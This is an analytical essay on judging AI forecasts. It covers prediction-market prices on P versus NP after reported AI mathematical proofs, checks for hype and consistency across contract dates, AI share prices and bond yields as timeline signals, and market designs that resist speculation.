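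Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term AI timelines are reliable either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that, since the group was about right on benchmarks, one could naively conclude that its 2030 date is on track. But people who agree on next year's test scores can disagree by decades about when AI will replace human workers, because they disagree about how much the tests have to do with it. The 2022 tournament found no relation between accuracy on its short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. After nine months in which AI progress exceeded their forecasts, LEAP's experts raised their rating of AI's expected importance by 2040 only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, according to the Forecasting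 Research Institute.

The right adjustment for the 20-cent contract in the last section depends on what settles it. If it is a score on a computer-marked test, the record supports an estimate at the top of the 14% to 20% best-guess range, or somewhat above it when the trend line points there. If it is a company's announcement, or a robot that works in ordinary homes, the record gives no reason to go above 14%. For AGI, the record is a stronger reason to widen the range of dates than to move it earlier. The next real test comes in 2030, when the tournament settles whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

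## Telling a hype-driven price jump from a response to news

When a crowd that has underestimated AI for years catches up, its forecast has to move a long way, and the jump looks much like the start of a bubble on a price chart. Kalshi's contracts on P versus NP are a good case for learning to tell the two apart. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one much faster than trying them all. Most researchers think no fast method exists (P ≠ NP). The contracts are about whether someone proves either answer by a given date.

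On November 25, 2026, after the "before 2028" contract had jumped from 5% to over 50%, the "before 2027" contract was at 16% with 37 days left. Mowshowitz thought 16% was too high but had no strong opinion on the new "before 2028" price.

### What the news was worth

The Riemann proof showed that AI could settle the most famous problem in mathematics, but it has no direct bearing on how fast computers can solve things. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on November 23, are much more relevant to that question. They show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a formula applied to a square grid of numbers, in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the grid's size. Researchers had regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine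 in my kitchen*.

The next day, OpenAI released a proof of exactly how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) must grow as the matrices get larger. This surprised the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson even more. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that such a proof has to rule out every faster method, as a proof of P ≠ NP would, and that he had never expected it to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The post ends with his feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

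The same results did not change the view of Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, at all. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that methods limited to adding and multiplying may be much weaker than ordinary computation. Trying random numbers can show whether such a calculation ever gives anything but zero, whereas the matching question about a simple circuit of ANDs and ORs is as hard as any problem that P versus NP covers. The new proofs therefore provide no technique for handling everything a computer can do. The multiplication result is also about the number of arithmetic steps, so the same objection seems to apply to it.

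Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by man or machine. He held much the same view on November 4, before any of these proofs, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). In that post he admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own proofs, and that less than five years later it was finding the proofs itself. So he is a better guide to why the problem is hard than to how long AI will take to solve it. One reader made a similar point under the December post, arguing that if AI can soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, being sure it will fail is like being sure that people would fail for centuries.

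A base rate gives a rough idea of how far the price should have moved. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. If that rate continued and applied equally to every remaining problem, the probability of a given one being resolved in the 13 months before 2028 would be 1 − 0.68^(13/6), or about 57%. That is close to Kalshi's price, but the remaining problems are probably harder than the resolved ones. If the rate for P versus NP is half the average, the probability is 34%, and at a tenth of the average it is 8%. Even 8% is more than the price a week earlier, although the news in October already justified a price near that level, so part of the jump was a late correction. Whether the price should have stopped at 15% or 50% depends mostly on how much harder P versus NP is than the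 other famous problems, which Aaronson and Fortnow disagree about.

In October, OpenAI and then Anthropic also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the belief that P ≠ NP, which made P = NP slightly more plausible. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, said that researchers should put "a little more weight" on P = NP, according to Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026). Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after that result, then rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. These percentages are about which answer is right, but when asked to guess when a proof would come, Aaronson declined to choose between tomorrow and a year from now.

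There was also plenty of excitement. Raw Story collected posts from people who feared that AI was about to break the encryption behind banking, including one who said bitcoin would be worth nothing. That would require both P = NP and a practical method, and Aaronson put the chance of P = NP at about 4%. People who confuse P = NP with P ≠ NP can still be right to buy the contract, because it covers both answers. But Mowshowitz learned of the market from a post about the jump by the finance writer Patrick McKenzie, so the price rise was also attracting attention.

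Rumors are harder to classify, because buying on one looks like hype even when the rumor may be true. On November 28, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported talk that AI laboratories held results too dangerous to publish. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, took the talk seriously because many earlier rumors about the laboratories' mathematics had turned out to be correct. Aaronson's specific information was about a coming code-breaking result that would not endanger any system in use, which falls short of a proof about P versus NP. McKenzie had not traded, partly from doubt about having better sources than the buyers.

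### Comparing the dates with one another

A reader can check whether contracts on the same event with different deadlines have consistent prices. A contract for "before 2029" covers everything that "before 2028" covers, so it should never be cheaper. Suppose Yes costs 52 cents on the earlier contract and 48 cents on the later one. A trader can buy No on the earlier contract for 48 cents and Yes on the later one for 48. At least one of them will pay a dollar, so the trader gets back at least a dollar for 96 cents.

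A subtler check is to work out the chance that the prices imply for each separate year:

chance in a period, if nothing has happened before it = (later price − earlier price) ÷ (1 − earlier price)

For P versus NP, prices implied a 16% chance of a solution in the last 37 days of 2026. If there was none by then, the implied chance for 2027 was (0.50 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16), or about 40%. The daily chance was therefore more than three times as high in those 37 days as in 2027. If it had stayed that high through 2027, the price for "before 2028" would have been about 85%.

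Traders could consistently hold both prices if they thought a laboratory might already have a proof and be about to publish it. Checking it need not take long, since the computer check of the Riemann proof was complete the day after its release, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But without such private knowledge, there is little reason for late 2026 to be so much more promising than 2027. This supports Mowshowitz's view that 16% was too high, and of the prices in the set, it looks the most like hype.

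The same arithmetic gives a way to check the later dates, which Mowshowitz thought were priced too low. Suppose the price for "before 2028" is 50% and the chance of a proof then drops to 20% a year, half the rate for 2027. The price should be 60% for "before 2029", 68% for "before 2030", and about 90% for "before 2035". Much lower prices would imply that traders expected a proof either soon or not for a long time. Someone torn between Aaronson and Fortnow might expect this. If there is a 55% chance that the problem is within AI's reach, and AI would then very probably solve it by the end of 2027, the price for "before 2035" should be barely higher than the price for "before 2028". The cost of waiting for a payout would lower the later prices further.

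Prices can fail this check even without hype. Kalshi also runs contracts on when the Clay Mathematics Institute will next award a Millennium Prize, which requires an official announcement and not just a proof. The table takes June 2026 prices from Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* and applies the formula above to them.

| Contract | Price | Added period | Chance in that period, if no award before it |
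|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3% | Rest of 2026 | 3% |
| Before 2028 | 13% | 2027 | 10% |
| Before 2029 | 33% | 2028 | 23% |
| Before 2030 | 38% | 2029 | 7% |
| Before 2035 | 58% | 2030 to 2034 | 32%, or about 7% a year |

The P versus NP prices imply that an award is three times as likely in 2028 as in 2029, which is hard to justify. Thin trading is the most likely cause of the gap, since a trader who notices the odd year has no risk-free way to profit from it and would have to tie up money until 2029 or later. An odd pattern in these prices is therefore weaker evidence of hype than it would be in a busy market, though it still shows which dates are least reliable.

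### How far a fair price can jump

A contract at 5 cents can rise to 50 without anyone having made a mistake, but this should not happen often. Suppose a trader buys at 5 cents, planning to sell if the price ever reaches 50 and otherwise to hold the contract to the end. If 5 cents is the fair price, the plan breaks even on average, leaving waiting costs aside. The trader collects 50 cents each time the price gets there. If that happened more than one time in ten, the plan would bring in more than 5 cents on average, and 5 cents would have been too cheap. So:

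highest chance that a fair price ever reaches a given level = starting price ÷ that level

If the P versus NP contract was fairly priced at 5 cents, the chance of it ever reaching 50 cents was at most 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%. About half of the fairly priced contracts that make such a rise should still resolve to no. If the problem is still open at the end of 2027, that would therefore not prove that 50% was wrong.

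A one-in-ten event is mildly surprising, but less so here for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that the starting price was right. If the fair price in mid-November was 15%, as the base rate would allow, the chance of reaching 50% was up to 30%. The test can show that the old and new prices are hard to reconcile, but not which one was wrong. Second, nobody would be discussing the contract if it had stayed at 5%. Among 30 unrelated contracts at that price, as many as three could be expected to reach 50% at some point.

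Kalshi's general record suggests the opposite. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied over 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap ones won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees. If a typical 5-cent contract is worth less than 5 cents, it should reach 50 cents less than one time in ten. But that average covers every subject on the exchange, and the recent forecasts of AI mathematics were too low.

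### Movement across many contracts

Prices that swing back and forth on hype move more than the news can justify, and there is a way to say how much movement is too much. Take every change in a contract's price from now until it settles, square each one, and add them up. For a fair price p, the average total is:

expected sum of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

If a contract is fairly priced at 5%, the squares of its price changes should add up to 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, on average by the time it settles. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin set out this result in 2021 as a test of whether people revise their beliefs sensibly. Suppose a hundred such contracts each settle in a single step. In 95 of them the price drops from 0.05 to zero, a squared change of 0.0025. In the other five it rises from 0.05 to 1, a squared change of 0.9025. The average across the hundred is 0.0475. The average stays the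 same if the news comes out bit by bit, because nobody can predict a change in a fair price from the changes before it.

The P versus NP contract went from 0.05 to 0.50 between two readings a week apart. The square of that change is 0.2025, more than four times the 0.0475 expected for the total of squared price changes over the contract's whole life. If 0.50 is now a fair price, another 0.25 should follow on average before the contract settles. But a single contract can't show that a market's prices are wrong. In the simple case, every contract's total is either far below 0.0475 or far above it, so even a market with perfect prices would produce a few very large totals.

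The average becomes informative with a hundred separate contracts. In the single-step case, chance would typically move it by about 0.02 in either direction. An average of 0.06 would mean little, but 0.15 would be strong evidence that prices were moving too much. This requires contracts that respond to different news. Kalshi's P versus NP contracts for different dates all respond to the same announcements, so together they count for little more than one contract.

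Anyone applying this test to AI contracts should use the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, because in a thin market the last traded price can hop between 18 and 22 cents as buyers and sellers take turns. Each hop adds 0.0016 to the measured movement, so 30 hops add 0.048, enough to use up the entire allowance of a 5% contract even if nobody changes their mind. Too much movement is therefore evidence of noisy prices, but attributing the noise to hype requires further evidence.

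### Forecasts that nobody can resell

Traders may bid up a contract because they hope to sell it to someone more excited, but that hope can't raise a survey answer. A gap that opens between the two during a jump is therefore a reason for suspicion, after allowing for differences between the questions. Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* is partly like a survey, because its users can sell their shares but only for play money. It stood at 45% in a copy from May 2026, up from 33% the previous December. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, that implies about a 4% chance before 2028, so Kalshi's 5% in mid-November was in line with it. A week later, Kalshi's traders put a higher chance on the next 13 months than Manifold's had put on the next 23 years. However, Manifold's May price is too old to show whether Kalshi's new price was reasonable, and Manifold's rules count only proofs in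 which AI supplied a key part.

Survey forecasts that autumn were also too low, even though there was no resale to distort them. Williams reports that the superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the Riemann hypothesis was. If a market had put the chance at 30%, this test would have pointed to hype, even though the market would have been the better forecast. The test can detect speculation, but it doesn't help when the whole crowd has misjudged how fast AI is moving.

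After the jump, the experts best placed to judge P versus NP did not agree on a probability near 50%. Fortnow's expectation implies a chance close to zero before 2028, while Aaronson's is consistent with almost any figure. The average of two such views can be near 50% even if neither expert believes that figure, and the price then reflects their disagreement more than the evidence.

### Watching for a reversal

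After a fair response to news, a price does not move in either direction on average, while after an overreaction it tends to reverse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a case from earlier in 2026, when the US government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company. A perpetual future that tracks Anthropic's value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion that year dropped from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%. Traders probably overreacted at first, though some of the recovery could have been a response to later news about how much the label would matter.

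A sharper move came in the Millennium Prize contracts, where the price for an award before 2028 fell from 40% to 16% on February 10, 2026. That is according to machine-written market notes from Octagon AI, which found no news that day to explain the fall. Only about 5,500 contracts had changed hands in that market, so one or two buyers could have pushed the price up to 40%. The price was 13% in June, so the 40% had been the mistake.

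Prices of dated contracts also need to be corrected for the passage of time, because they fall as the deadline approaches without the event. P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote about it, so a "before 2027" contract fairly priced at 16% on November 25 should have fallen to about 13% by then, even if hype had not faded. The late-November prices also imply about a 40% chance of a proof in 2027 if none arrives in 2026. In that case, the "before 2028" contract should fall from 50% to about 40% by New Year's Day. A drop to 15% with no bad news for AI mathematics would be good evidence that traders had overreacted in November.

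## Reading AI share prices and interest rates as forecasts

Unlike a dated contract, a share never settles, and an investor can hold one for twenty years without anybody announcing what it was worth.

Among the prices used to forecast AI, share prices are the most like those of the assets that produced bubbles in laboratory experiments. Most buyers count on resale, and short selling is costly. New money also raises share prices more than the prices of AGI contracts, because a company's share count changes slowly and new buyers have to bid for existing shares. But companies report profits every quarter, which gives investors a regular check that traders in AGI contracts lack.

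### Turning a share price into a date

Even a share with no bubble in it is hard to convert into a timeline. Suppose a company earns nothing until powerful AI arrives in T years and then pays its owners the same profit every year. If investors want a return of 10% a year:

value today = (yearly profit ÷ 0.10) ÷ 1.10^T

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the range that Polymarket traders thought most likely for Anthropic's first stock-market valuation in early November 2026. Suppose also that AI will earn the whole industry $1 trillion a year once it arrives.

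| | AI arrives in 3 years | AI arrives in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Company's yearly profit after that | $200 billion | $471 billion |
| Its part of the industry's profit | 20% | 47% |
| Value today | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Value if investors want 11% | $1.33 trillion | $1.22 trillion |

The same share price fits a fast AI timeline with strong competition or a slow one in which a single company takes nearly half the profit, so we can't infer the timeline from the price alone.

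Changes in the price are just as ambiguous. In this example, a 12% fall could mean that investors expect AI to arrive about 16 months later than before, or that they expect the company to keep 12% less profit. With AI three years away, it could also mean that they now want a return of 11% a year instead of 10%, perhaps because interest rates have risen.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives further reasons why shares are a poor gauge of AI timelines. If investors expected AI to wipe out humanity, shares would be worth little however soon they expected it. A government might seize a company that built transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away profits above some limit. The first company to build it may also be private. For example, Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public in early November 2026, so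 share indexes left out the developer of the model that was about to help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Chip makers earn money when other companies build data centers, whether or not the AI that runs in them ever matches a human professional. Their share prices are therefore closer to a forecast of data center construction than of AGI.

### The fall 2026 sell-off

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on October 6, 2026. On November 5 it fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, which left it nearly 12% below the record. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD lost 9% and 17% that day, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

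Investors' reported reasons for selling had little to do with AI's capabilities. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared closer scrutiny of AI and more local opposition to data centers. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the data center capacity due to open in the US in 2028. Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller data center companies to borrow, and investors already doubted that the heavy spending on AI would pay off. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* also mentions high valuations, the reason that comes closest to describing a bubble.

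Journalists' explanations for a market fall are weak evidence because they are gathered from analysts within hours. The pattern of losses is better evidence, and it supports the same explanation. CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow heavily to rent out computing power, fell 10% and 15% on November 5, and each had lost at least half its value since October 6. Alphabet, which owns one of the leading AI laboratories, fell 2.2%. It would probably have fallen more if investors had suddenly decided that powerful AI was further away, although its search business protects it.

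The timing also doesn't fit a loss of faith in AI's abilities. The record close on October 6 came on the day OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts. US shares fell again on November 20, the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, and the Nasdaq was below its level at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026). Within days, Kalshi's traders had raised the chance of a solution to P versus NP tenfold. Anyone using AI share prices to gauge AI progress that autumn would have got the direction wrong.

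The sell-off could still carry some information about timelines. If pauses do remove 30% of the new capacity planned for 2028, labs will have less computing power to train models, and progress may slow. More capable AI can also lower share prices by making regulation more likely.

One price from that day does relate to a defined event within a set period. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to pay its debts, and the price of five-year cover on CoreWeave reached a record of about 12.7% of the insured sum per year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a chance of default of roughly 21% a year, or 65% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk. This forecast is much more specific than a share price, but it concerns only one company's debts, and CoreWeave could go bankrupt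 while the models running on its chips keep improving.

Prediction markets on share prices gave little warning of the fall. Kalshi traders put the chance that the S&P 500 index of large US companies would pass 8,000 in 2026 at 72% on October 13 and 6% on November 20. Thoelcke (2026), in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop*, reports that Polymarket traders had predicted Nvidia's direction correctly nearly 79% of the time across hundreds of markets before they missed the October fall. Neither miss is strong evidence that these markets are unreliable. By the formula in the last section, a fairly priced No contract can rise from 28 to 94 cents up to 30% of the time.

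### What "the AI bubble bursts" meant

On October 10, four days after the Nasdaq's record, 24/7 Wall St. presented Polymarket's 6% price for the AI bubble bursting as a "94% chance the AI trade holds through December". Less than four weeks later, investors in AI shares had lost heavily.

The contract never asked whether AI shares would hold up. Its rules require at least three events from a list, which Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* and a copy of Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by* page set out. The list includes:

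- Nvidia's shares closing 50% below their all-time high
- a large fund of chip stocks closing 40% below its high
- OpenAI or Anthropic declaring bankruptcy
- another company acquiring OpenAI
- the price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, staying at $1 or less for five days
- a 50% fall from the high at any of five hardware suppliers, such as TSMC or Broadcom

A chip fund that has lost a quarter of its value would have to lose another fifth of what remains to reach the 40% threshold, and that would satisfy only one condition for Yes. CoreWeave and Nebius are not among the five suppliers. Someone who predicted the sell-off correctly could still have lost money betting on Yes.

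The rules are also ambiguous. The events must occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which could mean within 90 days of one another or within 90 days of the deadline. Traders had put over $2 million into the December contract by August, which made it a busy market by the standards of AI questions, but they were still betting partly on how someone would interpret the rule.

The price had been 24% in May and, according to Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* page, 12% in August. Most of the decline came from there being less time left for a burst to happen, not from growing confidence in AI shares. If the chance of a burst in any month had stayed the same since May, the price should have fallen from 24% to about 15% by mid-August and 9% by October 10. It fell further, to 6%, so traders did become somewhat calmer, but by less than the fourfold drop suggests.

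### Why real interest rates should reveal a timeline

Interest rates on government debt avoid several of these problems, because nobody has to guess which company will win. Chow and colleagues argue that if people expected AI to soon cause either explosive economic growth or human extinction, long-term real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would be high today.

The reasoning starts with saving. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. With fewer savers and more borrowers, lenders can charge more. Economists write the simplest version, known as the Ramsey rule, as:

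r = ρ + g ÷ σ

In the equation r = ρ + σg, r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later. A risk of extinction adds to ρ. The parameter σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending from year to year. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have had. Growth of 30% a year, a common definition of explosive growth, gives 31%.

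Nobody is certain of 30% growth, so it is more useful to model a modest chance of it. If people saw a 10% chance of 30% growth in some future year and otherwise expected 1%, the same model gives a real rate for that year of about 4.3%. That is a large rise from 2%, but an aging population or heavy government borrowing could offset a rise of that size or cause a similar one.

In a forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year debt were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. The later paper gives evidence that real rates do rise with expected growth. Across many countries, when forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at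 most 10% of the variation in rates, and no country in the data had a growth forecast anywhere near 30%.

### Replies to the argument

Uncertainty about growth can lower real interest rates. People who fear that AI might leave them poorer save more as a precaution, even if they expect growth on average. Chow and colleagues include this effect, which subtracts half the variance of growth from the real rate when σ is 1. If growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the real rate falls by only half a point, so this effect can't cancel an expectation of explosive growth.

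The distribution of AI's gains also affects interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper in which Caleb Maresca models an economy where AI automates most human labor. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe debt falls to near zero. If AI's gains go to people who own shares, everyone else may expect to become poorer and want safe savings. In that economy, low interest rates would be consistent with rapid AI progress.

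Growth may also not reduce how much people value extra money. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the same blog, Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss a related case, from the economist Philip Trammell, in which AI creates new products so desirable that an extra dollar stays as valuable as before. People would then keep saving for the future, so growth would not raise interest rates, though extinction risk still would.

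Investors also have little incentive to correct a wrong interest rate. An investor who expects explosive growth in 2035 can bet that bond prices will fall, but gains only if other investors come to agree before then. The bet pays nothing if AI kills everyone, and the winnings hardly matter if AI makes everyone rich. The long-horizon problem is therefore worse for interest rates than for Kalshi markets.

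### What bond yields did when new models came out

To test whether bond investors react to AI news, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, measured how bond yields changed around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth. Instead, they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average between 15 trading days before a release and 15 days after.

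To check whether the fall in yields around releases was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured how yields changed around them. For ten-year US government debt, random dates produced an average change that large only about 3% of the time. Over a shorter window of five days either side, the fall was not statistically significant. Yields moved about as much around releases as at other times, but they tended to move down, the opposite of what Andrews and Farboodi had expected.

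With 17 release dates in two years, that result could easily have been due to chance. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, extended the study to 30 dates through December 2025 and found the same pattern. Yields at some maturities fell by over 0.1 points, and the falls lasted about six weeks. They also counted a release as good news about AI progress if the Metaculus crowd's date for general AI moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the date moved later. Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases. The result held when they dropped any one, two or three releases, and when they controlled for other economic news.

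Bond investors seem to react to AI, but it is unclear what they believe. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an end to scarcity, and the model can't distinguish them because money loses its use in either case.

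The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* gives the opposite reading. Faster growth brings the US government much more tax revenue and only slightly more spending, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. By its estimate, an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth should lower yields by about 0.7 points. The 0.09-point fall in ten-year yields around the 2023–24 releases would then mean that investors had raised their growth forecast by about 0.013 points. In the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, with a standard assumption about risk aversion, the same releases lowered expected growth by about 0.066 points. The same fall in yields can therefore mean that investors expect faster or slower growth, depending on the theory.

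Later work makes it harder to explain the changes in yields with a single cause. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. It is not obvious why safer government debt, or a gloomier view of growth, would depend on who can download the model.

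These findings weaken the case for using interest rates to date AI milestones more than they weaken the original argument. A tenth of a point is tiny beside the 29-point rise that the Ramsey rule predicts if explosive growth is certain. Low real rates are still fair evidence that most bond investors don't expect everyone to become enormously richer within a few years. They are poor evidence about when AI will match human professionals, because in Maresca's model most labor is automated and rates are near zero. Bond investors could also be as slow to react as the forecasters who put the Riemann proof in the 2040s.

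Companies' own spending points toward faster growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about double that. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi summarize the paper as finding that such spending implies high expected growth, with large uncertainty. Spending on that scale is harder to fake than a press release about AGI, but it doesn't show that managers are confident powerful AI will arrive soon. A company that sees a one in three chance of that may still build data centers if being left without them would be worse than having too many.

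## Designing a forecast or market that resists speculation

Share prices and bond yields were not designed to forecast AI, so readers have to take them as they are. Organizers of a prediction market or forecasting tournament can choose the question, the dates, the trading rule and who may take part. There is experimental evidence on most of these choices, but it is much better for some than for others.

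### The question and who settles it

A good question resolves soon, on something outsiders can measure, with evidence arriving along the way. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score near the maximum and the test can no longer tell them apart. A five-year contract on one benchmark will therefore probably outlast the benchmark's usefulness. They recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, and tests whose owners keep adding questions and keep the answers private. This is a reason to write contracts that name an organization that will keep measuring, rather than a single test, even though the organization then has more discretion over the result.

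Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters and evaluators to be independent of the companies they study, but that independence doesn't protect evaluators from traders. Commenters on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay about forecasting grants, mention an investigation into whether someone tampered with an airport thermometer that settled a Polymarket bet. They also mention death threats against a journalist over a report on a missile attack that traders had bet on. Larger stakes give people more reason to interfere with evaluators, so capping the stakes gives evaluators some protection.

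### Successive dates

Contracts with successive deadlines let traders learn from the early ones. The most similar laboratory design is the futures market described earlier. *Experimental studies in monetary theory, industrial organization, and financial markets*, a dissertation, gives two reasons why futures might prevent bubbles. They could give traders a shared idea of later prices, and they could spare them from reasoning backward through all fifteen periods. If shares for period 15 already sell for 24, the value of the one remaining dividend, a trader hoping to resell at 200 in period 14 can see that the next buyer could not recover the money.

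Futures markets seem to curb bubbles better when they price more of the later dates. Porter and Smith's *Futures Contracting and Dividend Uncertainty in Experimental Asset Markets* (1995) had a futures market only for period 8. According to the regression in their review, it cut the price swing among new traders by about half, but that estimate comes from five markets and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In *Futures Markets and Bubble Formation in Experimental Asset Markets* (2006), Noussair and Tucker opened a futures market for every period, and no bubbles formed in the shares themselves.

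Opening fifteen markets for one asset is cumbersome, so Noussair, Tucker and Xu (2014), in *A Futures Market Reduces Bubbles but Allows Greater Profit*, tried a single futures market for the last period, where backward reasoning starts. They ran 13 sessions in New Zealand and 12 in the Netherlands. In New Zealand, futures significantly lowered average overpricing (RD), from 0.12 to −0.08. Total error (RAD) also fell, from 0.23 to 0.16, but that could be chance. The Dutch students had no bubble even without futures, and their total error rose from 0.10 to 0.22 with them, which could also be chance. The futures market therefore lowered prices where they were too high, but there is little sign that it made them more accurate. In the version published as *Futures markets, cognitive ability, and mispricing in experimental asset markets* (2016), prices were also more volatile with futures.

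The futures themselves were overpriced. They started well above 24, and in New Zealand they did not come down until about period 9. Traders who did well on a cognitive reflection test sold them, and those who did badly bought them. Some of the speculation seems to have moved from the shares into the futures.

Dated AI contracts differ from futures because they pay according to whether an event happens by a set date, not according to a later price. An exchange could list a true future, such as a contract that pays whatever the "AGI before 2035" contract is trading at on January 1, 2028. Judging by the laboratory evidence, that future would probably attract more speculation than any other contract on offer, so a designer should leave it out.

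Selling shares in periods works better than selling shares in deadlines. A share in "2028" pays $1 if the milestone arrives during 2028. The price of "before 2029" is the sum of the prices of all the periods up to then, so a later deadline can never cost less than an earlier one. A trader who thinks one year is oddly cheap, as 2029 was in the June prices for the Millennium Prize, can buy that year alone for about 5 cents.

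### Clearing all trades at one price

On most exchanges people trade continuously, and every trade can have its own price. *Trading Institutions in Experimental Asset Markets* (Guler, Lugovskyy and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two rules that give everyone the same price. In a call market, each trader privately submits one offer to buy and one to sell, and a computer finds the price at which the orders balance. In tâtonnement, the computer announces a price, traders say how much they want to buy or sell at it, and the computer adjusts the price until the two sides match. In one period, the price started at 320, where traders wanted to buy 39 shares and sell none, then jumped to 398, where they wanted to sell 45 and buy none. It took 11 rounds to reach a price at which they wanted to buy 12 shares and sell 12.

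Guler and colleagues ran five markets under each trading rule, using the standard 15-period asset and 132 new traders. In the median market, the average gap between price and value was 82% of the value under continuous trading, 35% in the call market and 28% under tâtonnement. In a typical period, 27% of the shares changed hands under continuous trading, compared with about 10% under the other rules.

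The proposed explanation is that many traders start from the last price they saw and add a little. They can do this only once per period when each period has a single price, but after every trade when trading is continuous, so the optimism compounds within minutes. A computer model built on this assumption reproduced the larger bubbles under continuous trading.

Five markets per rule is a small sample. The call market's improvement over continuous trading in that gap was significant only when combined with tâtonnement, which the researchers tested in a different country. A single price also does not guarantee a small bubble. Guler and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Deck and others that tested two other one-price auctions. One suppressed bubbles, and the other did about as badly as continuous trading.

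Under continuous trading, people who scored well on cognitive reflection earned about 11% more than those who scored badly, but under the one-price rules the difference was not significant. This is good for newcomers but may be bad for a prediction market, where skilled traders' profits pay for research.

An AI market could match all its orders in one daily auction. This would stop buyers from reacting to one another within the hour, and it would combine the few orders in a thinly traded market. It would do less to prevent a slower price rise. The price of the P versus NP contract rose over about a week, long enough for about seven auctions, so buyers could still have reacted to earlier prices.

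### A market maker that can afford to lose

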